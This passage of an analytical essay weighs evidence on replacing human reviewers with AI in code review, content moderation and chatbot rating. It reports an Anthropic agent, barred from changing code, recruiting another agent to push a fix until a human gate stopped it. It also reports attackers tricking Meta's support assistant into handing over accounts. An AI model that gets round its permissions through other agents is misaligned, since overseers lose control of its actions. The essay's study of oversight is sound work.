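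Monperrus also leaves for future research whether agents find more defects than people in a controlled comparison, and whether related models miss the same defects. The claim about defects depends on the answers. One proposed safeguard requires several agents to agree before a change goes through. In Yang and colleagues' tests, combining three reviews raised GPT-5.6 Sol's detection by only about 2 to 5 percentage points, at more than three times the cost. Using a different model for each review did no better, as one would expect if the models tend to miss the same bugs.

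### Who reviews the code at AI companies

The companies that build coding agents have begun to remove human reviewers from their own work, though some describe their practices in more detail than others. OpenAI's best-documented case is an internal product on which human review became optional. According to Tessl, Lopopolo said that the team came to trust the quality of the agents' code out of necessity, when a third engineer joined and changes arrived faster than the team could review them. That explains why the team needed an automated check, but it is not evidence that the check was adequate. Lopopolo adds that nobody yet knows whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

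In Google's published account, described earlier, code review relies on approval by colleagues. For AI agents in general, Google Cloud recommends either a human in the loop or a policy engine, which is software that enforces fixed rules. That advice does not specify who reviews the code that Google's own models write.

Clinton says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges. Several AI reviewers examine each pull request, and Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or critical code. Some entire codebases still require human approval. For the rest, people audit a sample of the automated approvals, with more attention to the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer starts by posting comments for people to approve, and staff test it by trying to insert malicious changes.

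Anthropic's Claude Code team defends this approach in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The team says that asking whether a human read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The principle is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing what each check catches. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is an improvement, because those bugs got past the checks in place at the time, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

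Clinton also says that Anthropic's specialised review agents do not share blind spots. That is doubtful if they all run on similar models, since giving each agent a narrower task does not by itself make their errors independent.

An agent at Anthropic was allowed to diagnose failures but not to change production code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix on its behalf. A human review gate stopped the attempt. Counting reverts would miss this benefit of human review, because the fix was never merged.

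## Content moderation

Social platforms have nothing like the revert records that software companies keep, because people who receive a threat may not report it and people who lose a harmless post often don't appeal. But moderation offers one kind of evidence that code review lacks, because in 2020 several large platforms lost much of their human review within weeks and then got some of it back.

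### The 2020 experiment

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos and passes them to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. In March 2020 the pandemic forced the company to send many of those reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's choice between limiting removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, and letting the software remove videos unchecked, which would take down more harmless ones. YouTube chose to let the software remove them. For violent extremism and child safety it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

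YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter, according to Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video. YouTube said in its own post that removals more than doubled, but these totals imply a rise of 87 percent. An earlier report by Tubefilter (2020) put appeals at 325,000, up from 166,000. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from a quarter to half. YouTube therefore reinstated roughly 160,000 videos, up from about 40,000, and successful appeals rose from about 0.7 to 1.4 percent of removals.

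The true share of wrongful removals must have been higher, because fewer than 3 percent of removals led to an appeal. But it was probably well below half, since people whose videos broke the rules have less reason to appeal. YouTube also limited the damage by mostly not issuing strikes, its formal penalties against an account, for removals that no person had reviewed. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42 percent of the removed videos had no views.

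By September YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that a significant proportion of the extra videos removed had broken no rules, as quoted in the blog post *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). The reviewers had been correcting the software's false alarms, and without them YouTube had to either remove more videos that followed its rules or leave up more that broke them.

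Facebook and Instagram had a different problem. In some categories they removed much less than before, as these counts of posts they acted on show, in millions:

| 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
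| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020), the company's vice president of integrity, attributed the falls in removals of self-harm and child exploitation content to the shortage of reviewers. Rosen explained that reviewers' decisions in these categories also improve the software that finds identical and near-identical copies, so each missing decision may have left many copies online. Hate speech removals more than doubled over the same months, which Rosen put down to better software in several languages.

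Removal counts can't show what share of harmful posts Facebook caught, because nobody knows how many there were. The counts also change for reasons other than staffing. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) notes that Facebook's removals for suicide and self-injury had already dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million in the quarter before the steepest staff shortage. The recovery on Instagram is better evidence that the reviewers mattered, because it came as some of them returned and the company gave them the most sensitive posts first. However, Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, also credited improvements in AI.

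At the same time, Facebook lost some of its ability to measure mistakes. It could not always offer appeals, so their number fell to almost nothing, and it could not estimate how much violent content or nudity users were still seeing. Without receiving appeals, Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content. That is equal to about 6 percent of the quarter's removals in the category. A count of successful appeals would have left out these posts and shown hardly any errors by the software that quarter.

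The software of 2020 was far weaker than today's language models, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs. The episode is more useful as a warning that automation can affect some types of content differently from others. At one company in one quarter, automation coincided with more removals of hate speech and far fewer removals of self-harm posts, a difference that would not have been visible in a total for all removals.

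### Meta's move to language models

In January 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that its automated systems for finding violations had made too many mistakes. By May it was more confident, reporting that language models were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (quoted by the public radio station WYSU, 2025).

In March 2026, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that it would extend such models across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. Meta would deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed the company's current methods. People would still decide the riskiest cases, such as appeals against account closures and reports to the police, but Meta did not make the same promise about appeals over a single deleted post.

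Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. But Meta requires the model to beat current methods, which include older software and contractors working at speed. A model could do better than these and still be worse than an experienced reviewer with time to think.

Meta also had a financial motive to hurry. In the week before the announcement, Reuters reported that the company was planning large layoffs to help pay for its AI investments, according to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*. Meta's Irish spokesperson called that report speculative.

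In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the requests Meta used to send to human reviewers, and that Meta wanted to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. Other outlets differ on when Meta reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says only that it had already happened, and Social Media Today (2026) describes AI as handling half the work "now". The safest reading is that Meta had reached half by June 2026. A 2025 date is hard to reconcile with Meta's own description of early tests in March 2026.

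If that reading is right, Meta announced a change that would take several years, then automated half of these requests in about three months, unless much of the switch had happened before the announcement. Employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate performance measures. Meta rejects this criticism and denies that cost is the reason for the change, although the newspaper put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year.

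As with AI approval of code, success with the first half of the requests is weak evidence about the rest if Meta started with the easier ones. Suppose there are 500 easy requests and 400 hard ones. People misjudge 5 percent of each kind, while the model misjudges 2 percent of the easy ones and 12 percent of the hard ones. Automating the easy requests cuts errors on them from 25 to 10. Automating the hard ones as well raises errors on those from 20 to 48, for a total of 58, compared with 45 when people did everything.

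Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had used for moderation, to its own Muse Spark. A test of one model does not show how well another will perform, so after the switch Meta would need new tests to meet the condition it set in March.

### Lisbon, Barcelona and the employees' accounts

The cuts reached contractors first. On 18 November 2026 Accenture, which reviews content for Meta in Lisbon, announced plans to cut about 950 jobs from a group of some 1,400 people. RTP's *Accenture prepara saída de 17% dos trabalhadores em Portugal* (2026) reports that the company will seek voluntary departures and blames "significant changes" in its client's demand. Staff went on strike three days later. Their union wants Accenture to reverse the decision and called turnout very large, according to Jornal Económico's *Greve na Accenture regista hoje adesão “muito grande”, diz sindicato*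 (2026). Accenture's explanation does not mention AI, but one would expect demand to fall after Meta said it would use fewer vendors.

A fall in the number of moderators does not by itself show that machines have taken over their work. Telus, another contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after losing its Meta contract. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union is asking a court to cancel the redundancies, which it calls retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination.

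On 25 November the Guardian published accounts by Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams" and automated systems that miss nuance, especially outside English. Users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected than before. In Dupré's retelling, some teams have only two-thirds or half of their former staff, but *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some teams lost half or two-thirds, which is a larger cut.

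The same article cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate. The increase fits the employees' complaints, but it could also mean that more people heard of the group and contacted it. The count also doesn't measure how many of the takedowns were wrong.

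### Testing Meta's 13 percent

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. This would be a real improvement, since software that is merely stricter normally finds more violations but also makes more mistakes. Because these figures are averages, the systems could still do worse than people on some kinds of content.

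Suppose that 90 percent of posts are in one language and the rest are in many others, and that people make 10 errors per 100 posts in all of them. A new system does better in the main language and worse elsewhere:

| | Share of posts | Errors per 100 posts: people | Errors per 100 posts: AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 90% | 10 | 8 |
| Other languages | 10% | 10 | 15 |
| All posts | 100% | 10 | 8.7 |

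The average falls by 13 percent, while speakers of the smaller languages experience 50 percent more errors. These numbers are invented, and Meta's system may have improved in every language, but Meta's figure would be the same either way. So the employees' complaint about other languages and Meta's claim of fewer mistakes can both be true.

An average over types of violation can also hide a drop in the detection of serious ones. If people find 900 spam posts and 100 credible threats, and software finds 1,040 spam posts and 60 threats, the software has found 10 percent more violations but 40 percent fewer threats. Volume also matters, because a system that makes 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions will make 74 percent more mistakes in total.

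Meta could rule out the problem with languages without an enormous study. If people get 10 posts in 100 wrong and the software gets 15 wrong, having both judge about 700 posts in a language would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. Covering 80 languages would take 56,000 posts. Even at $10 per post for a careful reference verdict, the test would cost $560,000, far less than savings in the billions. Rare violations such as threats would need larger or specially chosen samples.

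Meta's published figures also leave out added detection. They compare the software with people, not with people and software working together.

### What is left to measure with

Meta's main public measure of missed content is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. The company takes a sample of views and has the posts labelled. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would help with this measurement, starting with its next reports.

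The estimate of how much violating content users see depends on who labels the content. The estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, which Meta attributed to better training and procedures for its reviewers. If retraining reviewers can change the estimate that much, replacing some of them with a model could change it too.

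The model that measures how often users see rule-breaking posts may miss the same posts as the model that moderates them. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 views are of posts that break the rules, and that 8 of those 20 are of coded threats neither model detects. Human labelling of the sample would put prevalence at 0.20 percent, while labelling by the measuring model would put it at 0.12 percent. Switching from people to the model would therefore appear to cut prevalence by 40 percent, even though users were seeing the same posts as before. Independent human labels for part of the sample could expose the gap. Meta has not said how much of the labelling AI will do.

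Other published figures are less informative than they sound. Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content people produced in a quarter. That is a share of all posts, almost all of which are harmless and stay up. It could still mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. The share of removals that were wrong would be a better measure of accuracy. A software bug also more than doubled false positives for a short time in late 2025 but barely changed the quarterly average.

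Appeals and user reports remain, and European law adds duties on appeals and staffing. But appeals reveal only wrongful removals, and users won't report violations they don't recognise or don't mind. Outsiders can also run their own tests. Before the pandemic, according to Gizmodo, the communication scholar Caitlin Carlson and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules, and Facebook took down about half. The researchers' judgement may have differed from the company's rules, but the result suggests that the human system was far from perfect. Repeating the test in several languages would check Meta's claim without relying on Meta's labels.

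### Two other failures at Meta

Two more events at Meta in 2026 often come up in arguments about replacing people, but neither is direct evidence about moderation.

In August Reuters reported on Project OT, a plan to have AI agents do much of the daily work of Meta's staff. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, the company considered shrinking many teams by up to 60 percent in two rounds of cuts. Meta says the figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams. The company laid off about 8,000 people in May. The night before those layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called off the second round, which was being planned for November. Reuters could not find out why, so the reversal does not prove that the technology had failed.

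Meta's internal figures suggest that its agents had too little supervision. An internal post blamed unchecked agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions", and major technical and security incidents rose 40 percent in a year. But changes to internal code rose 220 percent, so incidents per change may well have fallen. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, adds that some teams lost 30 to 40 percent of their members and that reassigned engineers took essential knowledge with them. All of this concerns engineering more than moderation. Cancelling the round would not have protected the moderators in Lisbon, who work for Accenture.

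The other event involved the AI support assistant that Meta introduced in March. In June, attackers got it to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The attack affected about 20,000 accounts, according to Social Media Today, and Meta says it has fixed the flaw. Requiring approval before any change of ownership might have stopped the attack. But it is unclear whether a person handled such requests before, since Meta presented the assistant as a faster alternative to searching help pages. The takeovers are better evidence against letting software perform sensitive actions unchecked than against automated moderation.

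Favourable examples are limited evidence of how well a company's AI tools work. In its March announcement, Meta praised an AI system for detecting an account takeover based on a new location, a changed password and an edited profile. Such a system can recognise suspicious patterns that a person would overlook, while another AI tool at the same company can be manipulated with a simple request.

### TikTok's cuts

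TikTok has made repeated cuts to the staff who write and enforce its rules. In 2025 it put more than 400 jobs at risk in London. It also dismissed about 300 people in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany that year, according to Dan Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026). In July 2026 it put 667 jobs at risk in Dublin, about 40 percent of its Irish staff. The same round of cuts affected staff in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Further layoffs in Dublin followed within weeks, as The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026) reported in September.

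The total overstates how much work went to AI. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that the July plan also created 321 new roles, and that other countries, outside vendors and AI would share the remaining work. One employee had noticed AI being used much more but doubted that it was the main reason for the cuts, because the workload in Dublin had fallen.

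In an open letter quoted by Dan Israel, the staff's union said the jobs at risk included those of people who write the rules, experts in particular languages, and specialists in child abuse material and violent extremism. Somebody has to notice when a rule that a model applies to millions of videos no longer fits. If these specialists leave, the company may lose the people best able to tell whether its automated check is working. The union has an interest in stressing their importance, but the new specialist roles suggest that TikTok also sees a need for some of this expertise.

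British MPs asked TikTok in 2025 for evidence that the London cuts would be safe. They said the plan "directly contradicts" the company's earlier emphasis on human moderators, The Independent reported. TikTok answered that its own analysis predicted a positive effect on safety, but it did not share the data or its risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). It pointed instead to its published statistics, according to which it took down over 99 percent of the violating content it removed before anyone reported it and more than 90 percent before anyone saw it.

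These figures show that TikTok acts quickly on what it finds, but not how much it misses. If 200 harmful videos go up and the company removes 99 on its own and one after a complaint, it can truthfully report that it made 99 percent of removals on its own, even though half of the videos are still online. GMX's *TikTok announces major redundancies amid AI content moderation push* reports that AI detected 97 percent of the content TikTok removed in early 2026, and this newer figure has the same problem. It measures AI's share of the detections, so it would rise if TikTok dismissed moderators who had been finding content the AI could not.

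### What moderators see

In 2025 Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators, and 12 said their AI tools made the job harder (reprinted in The Star as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*). A moderator in Kazakhstan said the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80 percent of the time. Another, who reviews African videos for TikTok under the pseudonym Kevin, put the failure rate at up to 70 percent. In one video of a speeding car, the tool had marked the fuel gauge instead of the speedometer.

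These percentages don't measure overall error rates, because moderators mostly see posts that the software could not settle. A tool that is right about nearly everything can therefore seem useless to them. They also have an interest in protecting their jobs, and the models have improved since. But platforms employ people to judge the hard posts, and the moderators' examples show how the software gets those posts wrong.

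Many of the examples depend on language or local knowledge. A moderator of Dutch videos said that the AI could not follow different dialects of Flemish. Others worried about adults grooming children in chats, where an invitation to move to another app can look innocent and predators change their wording as soon as filters detect it. Mike Pappas, who runs the AI moderation company Modulate, said that people are needed to notice when an ordinary word has become a slur. Meta claims that its newer models adapt quickly to coded language and work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. The models may be less accurate in some of these languages than in others, but even a mediocre model may be an improvement for speakers of languages that the old software did not cover.

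Kevin's complaint also gives the companies some hope, because he believes that the detailed corrections he spends time making are improving the tool. A second Nigerian moderator reported slurs that the software had missed, and it eventually began catching some of them, including a derogatory term in Hausa. High error rates in 2025 are therefore a reason to test the current model in each language rather than assume that it will always fail.

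Some companies require more than an average improvement. Roblox says it deploys AI only when the system does significantly better than people on both precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations it detects). That would be a demanding test if applied separately to each language and each serious kind of harm. Critics still doubt that Roblox's moderation is good enough, and several lawsuits accuse the company of failing to protect children.

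### The case for letting machines do it

Human moderators could never review everything users post. People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, and Roblox estimates that moderating its text and audio by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock. Without automated checks, most posts would go unchecked until somebody complained.

Machines are also better at some of the work. Meta reports that one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that another found twice as much sexual solicitation as its reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta chose these examples, but they are plausible and more specific than the 13 percent average. A scam may become visible only when software compares thousands of accounts, whereas a reviewer sees one at a time.

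The most humane argument for automation is that it would spare reviewers work that can do them lasting psychological harm. Part of their job is watching killings, mutilation and the abuse of children. "We are depressed. Real depression," Kevin, a reviewer, told Bloomberg. He did not intend to stay in the job for more than four years.

This harm to reviewers should be counted as part of the cost of human review. In the earlier worked example, a $10 review was worth having because it prevented $24 of harm. If the item is a graphic video, and watching it does the reviewer $15 worth of harm, the true cost is $25 and the review is no longer worth it. A company that doesn't pay for its contractors' later suffering will leave out that $15. It may then keep people watching such material for too long, just as ignoring harm to users can lead it to remove reviewers too early.

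Automation has already reduced some of this exposure. TikTok says its moderators removed 60 percent fewer shocking or graphic videos as software took on more of them. Software can also block copies of a video that someone has already judged, so nobody has to watch it again. It can also show upsetting images in black and white, which researchers say helps moderators' mental health.

Some of the most distressing posts are also among those where a moderation mistake matters most. Removals of self-harm and child exploitation content on Instagram fell sharply when reviewers went home in 2020, yet nobody should have to look at such content all day. Software can handle the obvious cases and leave the ambiguous ones to people, who would have shorter shifts and proper care. This costs more than ending a contract. Sending the work to cheaper vendors abroad, as TikTok plans to do with some of its moderation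 in Dublin, exposes other people to the same harm.

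## Labeling and rating AI outputs

When a rater picks the worse of two chatbot answers, the mistake usually affects nobody directly, because no user is waiting for either answer. But the rating may help to train a model that goes on to answer millions of people, so a mistake that many raters share can spread much further than a moderator's mistake, which affects one post.

### How a rating changes a chatbot

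In the usual training method, a reward model learns from people's comparisons to score answers, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score highly. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Developers also use comparisons for testing, for instance by counting how often raters prefer a new version's answers to the old one's.

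Careless raters do less damage in training than one might expect. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 88 percent of the time when they pay attention, but guess at random on 30 percent of items. They still choose the better answer about 77 percent of the time overall. The reward model learns a gap of about 1.2 points between the two answers' scores instead of 2, but it still ranks them correctly, and more ratings make the ranking more certain.

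A consistent bias is worse than random error because collecting more ratings only reinforces it. If a judge treats greater length as worth one extra point, a longer answer that is really half a point worse wins 62 percent of the time, and a chatbot trained on those ratings learns to pad its answers. People have such biases too, but theirs differ and partly cancel out, whereas a single model doing all the rating applies the same bias every time.

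### When a model does the rating

In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit a list of written principles. A model then chose which of two answers followed the principles better, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness, though people still rated helpfulness. In 2023 Google researchers compared human and AI ratings in a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained one summarising model on each kind of rating and asked people to compare the summaries with those of a model trained on neither. People preferred the model trained on AI ratings 71 percent of the time and the one trained on human ratings 73 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. This is better evidence than how often AI and human labels match, because it tests the trained model's output, but summarising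 is a fairly easy task and those models are long out of date.

AI companies still pay for human ratings. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic describes using workers from data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." Preference selection is the task of comparing outputs. The passage doesn't give the share of comparisons that people make, so we can't tell from it whether that share is falling.

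AI raters might favour their own company's models. Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the bias was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for that model and for Opus 4.6, but larger for the earlier Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about open favouritism, but the test doesn't measure correlated errors, which can occur even when the model doesn't know who wrote the answer.

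### What a label costs

Three recent studies give prices for human labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and models decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) examined the labeling of opinions about particular features of a product or service. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) covered 1,000 social media posts about US elections, each with five yes-or-no labels.

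| Task | Who labels | Cost per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "they" | Crowd workers, nominal price | $40.98 |
| Meaning of "they" | Crowd workers, usable answers only | $93.33 |
| Meaning of "they" | Local students | $68.75 |
| Opinions | Three crowd workers per item | about £41 |
| Opinions | Model on the researchers' own hardware | at most $0.25 |
| Opinions | GPT-5.2 Pro | about $36 |
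| Election posts | One crowd worker | $13 |

In the pronoun study, the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers, many of whom were inattentive, and this more than doubled the price per usable label. Carefully recruited students cost less per usable label. A company that compares the cost of a model with the advertised price of a crowd worker may therefore underestimate what it would save by using the model.

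It may also underestimate the price of the model. The figures for the opinion task are estimates that assume about 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per item. GPT-5.2 Pro costs eight times as much per token written as per token read, and $0.36 per item corresponds to about 1,000 written tokens. If the model reasoned at length and wrote 5,000, the cost would rise to about $0.95, more than the three crowd workers together. A small model is far cheaper than people, but the strongest models may not be, and a company would most want to use those on the hard items.

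### Do models label as well as people?

A model's agreement with human annotators is hard to interpret when the annotators disagree among themselves. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between pairs of human annotators ranged from 0.507 to 0.694. One of the two domain experts agreed more with a non-expert than with the other expert. The researchers therefore substituted GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each annotator in turn and measured how agreement across the panel changed. This method avoids treating one expert as infallible, but a model could still agree closely with a panel that is wrong.

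Cheaper labels can lose information. In the same study, labels based on the data accompanying a video matched labels based on the video itself for 83.6 percent of 298 items. An AI rater that read only the accompanying data to save money would differ from someone who watched the video on about one item in six, even if it read that data perfectly.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. The models also disagreed more on tasks where the coders did. Crowd workers consistently agreed with the coders less than the models did. The researchers also gave crowd workers the ten texts on which models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. Two crowd labels for the same text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ in the group where models had agreed least.

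These results suggest that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or unclear instructions rather than from a weakness peculiar to AI. Disagreement between models is therefore a cheap way to identify difficult items, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to decide where experts should spend their time. But it misses items on which all the models confidently make the same mistake.

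Sensitive categories remain a weak point. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found that six models mostly agreed on the election posts, though Llama and Gemini were somewhat less consistent, and it names conspiracy as a label that needs improvement. Simple agreement rates can hide such problems when a label is rare. Two labellers who each flagged a random 5 percent of posts as conspiracy theories would agree on 90.5 percent of all posts.

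Crowd workers may be the wrong comparison for specialised work. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested models only against experts' labels because crowd workers might not be able to do the task. Outperforming crowd workers at judging chatbot answers about cancer treatment does not show that a model can replace an oncologist.

### The cuts at xAI and GlobalLogic

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of the people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the company told them it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions." That same week xAI promised to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* adds that the company dismissed more people after the team's new head told the remaining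 staff the layoffs were over. The company also gave annotators a 10 percent raise.

By March 2026 xAI was recruiting specialists such as traders, credit analysts and portfolio managers, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). It paused this hiring in June. *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the personnel department could not keep up with the applicants and that the pause was probably temporary. Days after the pause, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) put the number of experts on the team in the hundreds. xAI's post gave no starting figure, so it is unclear whether this was a tenfold increase.

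xAI's layoffs alone are weak evidence that AI replaced raters. The company said it wanted different people, not that a model had taken over the work. A model may have done so anyway, since a company whose AI can handle ordinary comparisons needs fewer generalists.

Goreja (2025) relays a Wired report that more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic lost their jobs without warning. According to Gizmodo's *Some People Are Definitely Losing Their Jobs Because of AI*, Wired also saw GlobalLogic documents suggesting that the company was using human ratings to train a system that could rate outputs automatically. But some workers heard that the project was winding down, and others suspected that the dismissals were linked to their protests over pay and job security.

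Each explanation would leave different evidence. If an automated rater took over, paid hours should have fallen while the number of rated answers held steady. If the project was winding down, both should have fallen. If the company was punishing protest, the work should have gone to other raters, and organisers should have lost their jobs at a higher rate than their colleagues. The press accounts don't include these figures. The explanations can also be true together, because an employer developing an automated rater has less to lose from dismissing people in a dispute.

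Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* says it was unclear whether the automated rater was ready. If it did replace the contractors, there is no public evidence that it was an adequate check. The article also reports that the programme required a master's degree or a PhD, so the GlobalLogic cuts were not simply a case of specialists replacing generalists.

### Meta's drafted engineers

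The most striking evidence that demand for expert data has not disappeared comes from Meta. In spring 2026 it moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit called Applied AI. Employees called the transfer "the draft" and, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026), called the unit "the gulag." *Conscripting engineers to make training data won't push AI* (ddp261, 2026) reports that the transferred staff wrote coding problems and the tests that check the answers, and graded code written by AI. About 4,500 to 5,000 of them were software engineers, roughly a fifth of Meta's total. These numbers come mainly from anonymous employees, and Meta has not published them. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) gives a larger figure of 7,000, but that includes people who moved to work on agents and apps, so it should not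 be used as a measure of labelling.

Meta uses engineers because data made by existing models is of limited help in teaching a new model to do what none of them can. People have to supply harder examples, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly argued that Meta's staff were more intelligent than outside contractors. This is an expensive way to obtain data. Gergely reports that when some senior engineers resigned, including at least one who had been drafted, Meta offered them between $400,000 and more than $1 million in shares over three years to stay. At $20 an hour, $400,000 would pay for 20,000 hours of ordinary rating. After the revolt, Meta let people choose whether to take part, according to The State of AI, citing a memo first reported by Business Insider.

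The engineers' transfer is still poor evidence that people continue to review AI outputs as before. When an engineer writes a problem and a test for it, software can use the test to grade any number of attempts without anyone reading them. The engineer exercises judgement once, in designing the test, instead of on each output. Most of these engineers had also not been raters before, so their transfer does not mean that people who lost rating jobs moved up to harder ones.

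### The Codifier's Curse

The demand for experts may itself be temporary because of the Codifier's Curse, described earlier, in which their corrections train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues express the growth of the knowledge available for automation as

*δ*(*A* + *K*)(*N* + *M*) + *βN*

Here *A* is public knowledge and *K* is a company's private data. *N* is time that experts spend on judgements nobody can yet reduce to a metric, and *M* is time spent on measurable work. The first term represents deliberate research, and *δ* is its productivity. The second term represents what software learns simply by recording experts at work, and *β* is how efficiently it captures their judgement.

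An individual expert does not benefit from refusing to label AI outputs if enough others accept. Suppose 1,000 specialists can each earn $50,000 by labelling, and labels from any 100 of them are enough to train a model that later costs every specialist $80,000 in lost work. A specialist who refuses while the others accept gives up the $50,000 and still loses the $80,000. Each therefore accepts, and each ends up $30,000 worse off than if all had refused. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

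Meta's plans fit the theory. The Star's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) reports that Saba, a Meta executive, said the end goal is for agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping products while staff monitor them. But the staff's revolt shows that experts who share an employer can sometimes act together, which is much harder for freelancers who never meet.

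The curse has benefits too, since a model trained on specialists' judgements can serve people who could never afford a specialist. The danger for oversight comes from errors that the labels don't cover. Suppose a model learns to catch 95 percent of the errors that specialists catch, and the company then stops hiring specialists. The remaining 5 percent will tend to be unusual errors with few examples in the training data, and fewer people will be paid to recognise them. Neither the specialist who sells the labels nor the company that buys them has to account for all the harm those errors do to users.

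No one knows how quickly this happens. Catalini and colleagues assume the capture rate *β* rather than measuring it, and their formula has no term for labels that go out of date. A tax adviser's corrections lose value when the tax law changes, and someone then has to supply new ones.

### Removal or a move to harder items?

Spending on experts can hide a large fall in the amount of human review. Suppose a company employs 500 generalists at $20 an hour, who each make 48 comparisons in an eight-hour day. It replaces them with 100 specialists at $100 an hour, who each complete four difficult items a day. The wage bill stays at $80,000 a day, but the number of human judgements falls from 24,000 to 400.

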